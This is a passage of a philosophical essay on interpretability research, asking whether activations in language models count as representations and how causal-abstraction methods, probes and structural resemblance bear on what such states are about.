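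Swaps can also mislead by activating a pathway that is normally dormant. The answer then changes as predicted, although the network doesn't usually produce it that way. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned of this problem, which Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) discuss in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that an explanation based on such a swap can still help people predict and control the network. That may be enough for an engineer who wants to change an answer, but not for someone who wants to know how the network normally reaches it.

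### When every algorithm fits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that does the task. The proof requires that the set of possible inputs be countable, as the set of finite texts is, and that different inputs lead to different activations at every layer. It also requires that, for every possible answer, each layer have some activations that would produce it, and that the network have enough room for the algorithm's variables. Real language models seem to come close to meeting these conditions.

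Roughly, the theorem holds because φ can itself carry out the algorithm's computation. Since each input produces distinct activations, φ can identify the input, compute the value of the algorithm's variable and put that value in the coordinates to be swapped. After a swap, φ⁻¹ can compute the algorithm's new output and return activations that make the rest of the network produce it. The mapping also supports counterfactuals, because the swaps succeed for every pair of inputs, so the standard reply to Putnam doesn't solve the problem here.

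The theorem covers only networks that can do the task, but Sutter and colleagues also experimented on some that couldn't. They tried to align an algorithm much like the one for Juana and Kristi with language models of 31 to 410 million weights. Only the two largest models learned the task. But with a sufficiently complex φ, the algorithm aligned perfectly with models of every size before training, when their weights were random. The largest model began to do the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but with the most complex φ, the algorithm aligned with it almost perfectly throughout.

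A network with random weights hasn't learned anything about who gives what to whom, so φ must have learned it. In another experiment, the alignment worked badly when the test sentences contained names that hadn't appeared in φ's training data, which suggests that φ had partly memorised how to handle particular names.

Linear maps gave more believable results. Their success roughly tracked the model's own performance and was nearly perfect only when the model was fully trained. Sutter and colleagues are somewhat inclined to conclude that the model represents this information linearly, but they say they can't formally justify it. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, so they may have learned part of it themselves.

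Sutter and colleagues didn't manage to fit every algorithm in practice. They also trained a small network to detect whether two pairs of inputs both had equal members or neither did. One proposed algorithm copied the first input and then computed the answer in a single step. The results of its swaps matched the network's only about 50% of the time, even with a complex φ. They attribute this to the map's limited capacity, since the information seemed to be in the network.

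### Several explanations of one network

Many explanations can pass the usual tests even when φ is limited. Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to check candidate explanations exhaustively. In one experiment, the network computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One algorithm for XOR computes whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then outputs 1 if only the first condition holds. Another computes whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then outputs 1 if either condition holds. These are incompatible explanations of the same network because their intermediate steps differ.

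This network had two hidden layers of three neurons. Méloux and colleagues found 85 parts of it that computed XOR perfectly when they removed everything else. On average, each part could be consistently interpreted as a set of logical steps in about 536 ways. They then started from just two algorithms and found 159 places in the network where swaps gave the right results every time, with some for each algorithm.

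One neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes "at least one" if we count 1 and above as "yes", and "both" if we count only 2 as "yes". We can often keep either interpretation by adjusting how we interpret the neurons after it.

Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. The median number of interpretations also rose with network size, from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. But the number fell when the researchers trained a network to compute several logical functions at once, at least up to four functions.

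These explanations of XOR contradict one another, unlike biologists' accounts of organs and cells, which are compatible. Méloux and colleagues mention the pragmatic response that the contradiction doesn't matter if each explanation lets us predict and control the network well enough. It does matter if we want to know which intermediate states the network has, because the explanations differ on those states.

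XOR is an extreme case because it has only four possible inputs, which give an explanation few chances to go wrong. The results with several functions suggest that a wider range of behaviour rules out more explanations, which is encouraging for language models. Still, we can't assume the problem disappears in larger systems. Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

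### Which restrictions have a reason behind them

Researchers can rule out contrived mappings by restricting the ones they allow. A restriction needs a better justification than that it gives neat results.

The best-justified restriction is that the network must use the state, since otherwise the state can't explain what the network does. Harding's three criteria for representation are that activations carry information about a property, that the system uses this information for its task, and that the activations can misrepresent the property. When a researcher removes the information to test for use, performance must get worse in the expected way. Suppose a model gives "is" a 99% probability and "are" 1%. Without information about whether the subject is singular or plural, it should give each about 50%. If it switches to "was" instead, its performance is worse, but this isn't evidence that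 it was using that information.

In "The man with the children waves at us", a clumsy edit might instead damage the model's record of which noun is the subject, which would cause the same errors as removing information about grammatical number. Harding therefore recommends further probes to check that the edit hasn't changed other properties.

If the language model BERT rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" because it has misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb, shifting its activations towards "noun" should make it more likely to accept the sentence.

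Whether a state meets these criteria depends on the task. Yetman, in *Representation in large language models*, objects that a representation should help to explain behaviour across many tasks, as a driver's map does. We do seem to want this from a representation. A researcher could answer the objection by testing the same state on several tasks.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) considers how much such tests can show, using the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If a probe predicts refusals from a layer's activations, this shows that the layer carries information about refusal, but not that it computes whether to refuse, because an earlier state might cause both the activations and the refusal. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, this shows that they affect refusal under the conditions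 tested. It doesn't show that they are *the* refusal mechanism, since there may be other routes to a refusal, or that the change would have the same effect on new kinds of request. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as claiming more than the methods supported.

They are more pessimistic about claims that a model would have refused a particular request if some state had been different. This seems too pessimistic when the claim is only about activations, because a researcher can rerun the network on the same request with one state changed. (A doctor can't do this with a patient.) But the pessimism is reasonable when the claim is about content. To find out what the model would have done if it had represented the request as harmless, the researcher must know which change to the activations would make it do so without changing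 anything else it represents.

Requiring probes to be linear is only partly justified. A network's next layer begins by taking weighted sums of the activations, so it can immediately use any feature that a weighted sum picks out. Harding treats a probe as a substitute for the later layers, which read the activations in a way we don't know, and suggests preferring linear probes unless there is evidence against them. But later layers can also combine activations in more complicated ways. Requiring linearity everywhere is therefore partly a matter of convenience, and it can make researchers miss information that the network uses. Linear probes of Othello-GPT failed at first because researchers had labelled the discs by colour.

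Requiring the mapping to be simple is well justified, because a simple mapping can do less of the computing itself. There is less justification for preferring a simpler algorithm, because training rewards a network for right answers and doesn't guarantee that it finds the algorithm with the fewest steps. Preferring the shortest explanation is therefore mostly a matter of convenience.

Generalisation to new inputs has a better justification, because a researcher can't fit a mapping to results she doesn't have yet. It applies in practice the requirement that mappings support counterfactuals. But the new inputs have to differ from the old ones in ways that matter. Sutter and colleagues' complex maps worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed on new names, and the early truth classifiers worked on new statements unless they contained "not". A researcher who claims to have found a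 state for the giver's position should therefore test the map on new names, longer stories and passive sentences, without readjusting it.

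## Whether content adds anything to the causal account

Suppose a researcher finds a state that passes these tests on new names, longer stories and passive sentences. She could still explain each of the network's answers without saying what the state is about, by listing every calculation between the prompt and the output. Chemero asked what we learn about a steam governor by adding that its arms represent the engine's speed, and the same question applies to the network.

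### One state described in three ways

In 2024 Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick gave language models a question with its answer, such as the capital of France and "Paris", followed by the same question about Poland. If the network had answered partway through its processing, its activations would have produced "Poland". It then added a vector to those activations, and the sum produced "Warsaw". The researchers copied this vector and added it to the activations for other countries, which produced "Beijing" for China and "Mogadishu" for Somalia. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), by the philosopher Iwan Williams, uses these results as a test case.

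A miniature version has two activations instead of thousands. Suppose the state for Poland is (2, 1), and the network adds o = (0, 3) to get (2, 4), which later layers turn into "Warsaw".

We can describe o by its numbers alone. Together with the weights, they are enough to calculate the result of any edit. We can also describe o by its relations to other states:

x(Poland) + o ≈ x(Warsaw)

x(China) + o ≈ x(Beijing)

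Here x(Poland) is the point that leads to the output "Poland", and so on. On this description, o is the step from one group of points to another. If someone rotated all the points and adjusted the later weights to match, the numbers would change, but o would still be that step. Finally, we can describe o by its content, as standing for the relation between a country and its capital.

The table compares what each description predicts. The last column uses an example from Williams, in which Poland moves its capital to Kraków and nobody retrains the model.

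| Description of o | Someone removes o | New input: Somalia | Poland moves its capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | The exact output, after recalculation | The exact output, after running the network | Same output |
| Relations | The state stays at the country's point | The state moves by the same step to another point | Same output |
| Content | The model fails to name the capital | "Mogadishu" | Same output, which is now false |

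If we know only the numbers, we have to run the network to learn what it does with Somalia, but if we know what o stands for, we can look up the answer in an atlas. We also need content to say that the network's answer is wrong after the capital moves, because nothing inside the network has changed.

An explanation that cites only what the vector stands for is less accurate. In the actual experiments, adding the vector had no effect in 37% of cases, and often it only moved the right city up the list of likely answers. Someone who knew only that o stood for "capital of" would have expected none of these failures, although someone with the numbers could have calculated each one in advance.

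### Ramsey's job description challenge

In the mid-1980s William Ramsey was a graduate student in San Diego, where researchers were developing an earlier generation of neural networks. When he asked them how the units functioned as representations, they often shrugged and asked what else the units could be doing. In *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey (2007) turned his question into the job description challenge, which requires anyone who calls a state a representation to explain how it serves as one in the system. Ward (2026) explains that Ramsey separates this challenge from the question of what gives a representation its content. A philosopher could fully explain why a state would mean Poland and not France without showing that the state does anything a switch doesn't do.

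Ramsey thinks that much of neuroscience and neural network research fails the challenge. Researchers often say that a cell represents edges because edges reliably trigger it and it then affects other cells. Ramsey calls this the receptor notion of representation and argues that such cells are only relays. Akagi's *Representation Re-construed* lists some of the cases Ramsey has in mind, including the mechanism that detects prey in a Venus flytrap. Grush (2008), in a review also called *Representation Reconsidered*, adds that on this notion the immune system's responses would represent diseases.

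In *Must cognition be representational?*, Ramsey (2015) complains that any causal intermediary now passes for a representation, and suggests why. Many cognitive scientists define cognition as processing over representations, much as Adams and Aizawa make non-derived content a condition of it. Anyone who wants a model to count as cognitive then has to find representations in it, which encourages very weak notions of representation. The definition also makes the claim that minds use representations impossible to refute by experiment, when it ought to be a hypothesis.

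Two kinds of state do pass Ramsey's test. The first kind is exchanged between the parts of a system that divides a task into smaller ones. If a machine multiplies by adding repeatedly, we have to treat what one part sends to the next as a number, or we can't describe the parts as adding. The second kind belongs to a model of something that the system uses to solve problems. Ramsey calls states of this second kind S-representations and develops the idea partly from Cummins.

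A single unit that responded to "Poland" and raised the probability of "Warsaw" would be a relay by this standard. The vector o is harder to dismiss as a relay, because its effect depends on the relative positions of the points for countries and capitals. If their arrangement matches the real pairing of countries with capitals, and the network answers by moving from one point to another, it is using something like a map.

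Ramsey associated S-representations with conventional computer programs and doubted that neural networks had them. Grush objects that the kind of system doesn't determine the kind of representation it uses. Some models of the brain borrow from control engineering and predict the result of a movement before it happens. They are quite unlike conventional programs, but their internal models should count as S-representations by Ramsey's standard. Othello-GPT also supports Grush's objection, since it is a neural network that picks moves by using states that mirror the board. Grush also expects brains to use representations for some tasks but not others.

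*Representation Re-construed* defends receptors by adding the condition that scientists ascribe representations of this kind only to systems they regard as organisms. This may describe how biologists talk, but it would be an odd rule for language models. Whether o represented anything would depend on whether we thought of the model as a sort of organism, and we couldn't find that out by experimenting on o.

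### Covariation without truth

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who defend radical enactivism, argue that covariation can never amount to content. Smoke covaries with fire, but smoke isn't true or false. Walmsley (2017), in *Please Explain*, reports their view that content involves truth, reference and implication, and that nobody has explained these in scientifically respectable terms. According to Steiner (2014), in *Enacting anti-representationalism*, they deny content only to basic cognition, such as reaching for things or following someone's gaze. They think content arises with language and other "shared, scaffolded practices".

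Hutto and Myin are right that covariation alone supplies no standard of correctness, but Walmsley replies that use can supply one. Hutto and Myin accept that the numeral "5" means five because of how people use it, and they see nothing mysterious in this. So a state inside a system could also get its content from how the system's parts use it, by passing it on and transforming it.

The comparison is imperfect because the layers of a network don't correct each other the way people do when someone misuses "5". Training does something similar by changing the weights after a wrong output, but then the standard of correctness comes from the training as well as from the use.

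Hutto and Myin also offer an alternative explanation of behaviour, based on the agent's past. Suppose a woman has walked round a sideboard in her hallway for years and keeps taking the same curve after somebody removes it. On their view, her history explains the curve, so we don't need to posit an inner record of the sideboard. Walmsley answers that her history can affect her steps today only through some mechanism in her now, and we still need to know what that mechanism is like. The same applies to a model that outputs "Warsaw" because of its training texts.

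Language models are an awkward case for radical enactivists, since everything they do involves language. Radical enactivists could say that a model's states have content because the model processes words that people use to make true and false claims. Or they could agree with Birhane and McGann that a model doesn't take part in human practices, in which case its fluent answers would lack content, just as radical enactivists think reaching for an object does.

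### Egan's gloss

In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Egan accepts that vehicles are real and that cognitive scientists can keep talking about content, but she denies that everyday content is part of the explanatory theory. For her, that theory consists of the mathematical function a system computes, the steps and structures by which it does so, and facts about which inner states normally covary with what in the surroundings. She thinks this is enough to explain why the system succeeds and why it occasionally fails.

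Everyday content is an "intentional gloss" on this theory. It connects the mathematics with the ability we wanted to explain, and helps us keep track of what is going on. It can also stand in for parts of the theory that nobody has worked out. The vision scientist David Marr, for example, called one structure EDGE before describing the processes that would use it. The best gloss depends on the theorist's purpose. Someone studying the frog's role in pond life may say that the frog's state represents flies, while someone studying its eyes may find "small dark moving thing" more useful.

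In the miniature network, the function is adding o, and the relevant facts are that certain points covary with the countries named in the prompt. The gloss is that the model "works out which city is Poland's capital". This fits how the network operates, because the later weights multiply (2, 4) in the same way regardless of what that point is about.

Egan concedes more to content than she may seem to. A gloss can be unjustified, as it would be if someone interpreted a system's states as share prices when the states didn't track the market. She also allows that a system's inputs and outputs represent the arguments and values of the mathematical function, so a kind of content remains within the theory itself. The facts about covariation already connect the network with something outside it. If Poland moved its capital, Egan could say that the state no longer matched the city where the government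 sits. Someone who said that the state had become false would be adding that the network was supposed to match that city. They would disagree about whether this standard belongs to the network or only to its users.

### Does accuracy explain success?

Nicholas Shea thinks the standard can belong to the system. In his 2018 book, *Representation in Cognitive Science*, he holds that correct representation explains successful behaviour and incorrect representation explains failure.

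Suppose the Polish government moves to another city. Two programs then post letters to it, and each gets the city from a language model. One model has learned of the move and the other hasn't. The multiplications in each model fully explain what the program prints on the envelope. They don't explain why only one letter arrives, because that also depends on where the government is. Any explanation of the difference has to mention whether each model matches the world. Egan could accept this, since her theory includes such facts, so the example supports Shea only if the model's states have the function of matching the world.

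In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman rejects the link between accuracy and success. His counterexample is a driver who holds an accurate map the wrong way round. The driver gets lost as reliably as he would arrive if he used the map normally, so Yetman concludes that a representation explains robust behaviour, whether success or failure.

This refutes the claim that accuracy guarantees success, but Shea doesn't need that claim. Among drivers who all use their maps in the normal way, those with accurate maps arrive more often, and accuracy explains the difference. Shea's explanation may also be correct for a driver who always holds the map upside down. If what a state stands for depends on how a system uses it, as Bechtel thinks, then for this driver the top of the map stands for south, and he fails because the map misrepresents the city to him. This reading is harder to accept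 for a printed map, which has a conventional way up, than for a network's activations, which have no such convention and can be interpreted only by how the network uses them.

Content also lets us group systems that have little in common internally. A database, two language models with different architectures and a clerk with an old atlas may all send letters to Warsaw after the move, and all need the same correction. A list of their records, activations and neurons would not show what they share.

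This argument requires a way to tell whether two networks share a content. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues compared models by checking whether pairs of inputs that were similar in one model's activations were also similar in another's. The match improved as models got bigger and better, even between text models and image models. Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that capable models converge because they all approximate one underlying reality.

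Landau and Keren deny that such matches settle what either model represents. They also report a technical problem, raised by Gröger and colleagues in 2026, that accidental matches are more likely in larger models. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, much of the alignment disappeared, leaving only more modest, local similarities. The evidence for shared content would be better if both models used the matching states for the same job, and if the same change to those states produced the same change in both models' answers.

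### Text or the world

o might concern only words, rather than countries and cities as we have assumed so far. If Poland moved its capital, most people would go on writing for a while that it was Warsaw. A model that also kept answering "Warsaw" would be mistaken if its states are about Poland, but correct if they are about what people write. The difference also affects what we can trust a model for, because a state that tracks how people write will reproduce a popular falsehood even when it is working as it should.

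In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a story about an octopus to question whether language models understand words. Two English speakers on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers one of the speakers itself. It may reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but it has never come across a coconut and has no way to connect the signal with one. Williams points out that the same worry applies to the models' internal states.

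The octopus is a serious problem for the view that causal links or covariation fix content. The causal chain from Poland to the network runs through people, their writing and the tokens in the prompt, and the network's state covaries most closely with the tokens. Egan describes the same difficulty for animals, since cats and catlike patterns on the retina cause the same state. The network's states may also covary with things indirectly, through words, but Williams thinks this link is hard to rely on because people constantly talk about what is absent, past, false or fictional.

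Structural resemblance offers another way to assign content to internal states. A map resembles a city in how its parts are related, regardless of how the mapmaker learned about the city. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that language models' activations for colour words partly mirror the similarities between the colours, although the models had learned only from text.

However, structural matches are easy to find. Distances between states in a frog's brain might by chance match distances between asteroids. Williams therefore asks two further questions. The first is whether the system's processing is sensitive to the relations between its states. The exact shades of a person's neurons might also mirror something, but nothing in the brain responds to those shades. The second is whether the system's success depends on how good the match is. The match with the asteroids fails this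 test, because nothing the frog does depends on them. In Williams's view, Merullo and colleagues' results suggest that some models are sensitive to the relation between the point for a country and the point for its capital.

The second question is harder to answer for language models, because the way people use words also reflects how the world is. A model might use only the patterns in that word use, and match the colours as a side effect.

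### What training makes a state for

We have to know what success is before we can ask whether a match contributes to it. Williams follows Shea in holding that a behaviour succeeds when it has the kind of result that helped to establish it in the past. By this standard, a frog succeeds when it catches a fly and fails when it catches a pellet.

Next-token training favours likely text whether or not it is true. For a model with only this training, "Warsaw" still counts as a success after the move as long as people keep writing it. But the people who rate answers during fine-tuning often mark down false ones. Williams argues that this makes truth part of what a fine-tuned model is for, so answering "Warsaw" after the move counts as a failure for that model.

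One might object that the raters reward what they believe, so raters who hadn't heard that the capital had moved would still approve of "Warsaw". Williams could reply that the raters used to approve of "Warsaw" because it was the capital, just as Shea says that snapping at dark things got the frog food because they were flies.

A model's overall purpose doesn't determine what each of its internal states represents. A model trained only to predict text might track real geography because this improves its predictions. For example, to continue a text by someone who is bad at geography, it might start from the true capital and then replace it with a mistake the writer would be likely to make. Similarly, a model fine-tuned to give true answers might get them from patterns of words rather than by tracking geography.

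Williams proposes an experiment to distinguish these possibilities. In many texts, "Australia" probably appears with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" with "Lagos" more often than with "Abuja". A researcher could shift the points in a layer to match the real capitals more closely, then shift them to match the word patterns, and see which change helps the model more. "Helps" would mean making its next tokens more probable for a model trained only on prediction, and making its answers truer for a fine-tuned one.

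In 2023, Yida Chen and colleagues trained probes to read the coordinates of cities from two models' activations. Pushing the activations away from a city's real position made the models much worse at naming its country, while pushing them towards it helped slightly. But the researchers didn't test the rival explanation that the activations match patterns in words. They also scored the answers against real geography, although neither model had been trained on human ratings. The result is good evidence that the models use these states, but it leaves open whether the states are about places or the words for them.

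### The Swampman and the first representation

A network with no training history is a problem for the view that training gives states their function. Landau and Keren discuss the philosopher Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact copy of a man, created by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. On theories that tie content to evolution, none of Swampman's states are about anything, even though he walks and talks as the man would.

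The equivalent for AI would be a file of random numbers that happened to match a trained model's weights. Adding o to its state for Poland would produce "Warsaw", and every other edit would have the same effect as in the original. A history can explain why a network has a state, but a different history wouldn't change what the network does next if everything inside it stayed the same. Bechtel's later view avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on history.

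Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but he thinks they acquire it as Swampman learns from his successes and failures. This is harder to apply to a model with fixed weights, such as the accidental network, which wouldn't learn from its answers. But people might keep running the network because its answers were useful, and Shea also thinks a behaviour can get a function by helping to keep a system in existence.

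In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Wu (2026) argues that theories of this kind can't explain how a system first comes to represent anything. Wu distinguishes three things: natural information, such as what smoke carries about fire; statistical encoding, which compresses regularities in data; and representation in a stronger sense. A representation in this sense stands for something, the system uses it in a way that is sensitive to what it stands for, and it can be wrong by a standard within the system's own organisation. Neural networks clearly have statistical encodings, but Wu leaves open whether they have representations in the stronger sense.

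The presupposition problem is that the main theories seem to start with a system that already represents. Theories like Millikan's rely on natural selection, which Wu doesn't dispute, but they also need a consumer that uses a state to guide behaviour. Wu thinks that describing the consumer this way already treats the system as one that represents. Explaining how the consumer came to use states this way raises the same problem again, which leads to a regress.

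This charge seems too strong for neural networks. We can describe how an induction circuit begins without mentioning content. One head starts to write a record of the previous token, another starts to respond to it, and training strengthens both because they improve the model's predictions. Training thus produces a consumer where there was none. Wu could answer that the result is only a statistical encoding, because nothing in the circuit registers its own mistakes. That is a reason to deny that the circuit represents in Wu's strong sense, but it doesn't show that the account of how the circuit arose was circular.

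Wu also suggests looking for the stronger kind of representation by finding cases where content and statistics diverge and seeing which the system follows. Wu cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which language models did worse when a problem's logic stayed the same but its wording or subject matter became less familiar. McCoy and colleagues' cipher results fit this pattern. Othello-GPT is evidence on the other side, because its predictions fitted the edited board even in positions that no legal game could reach.
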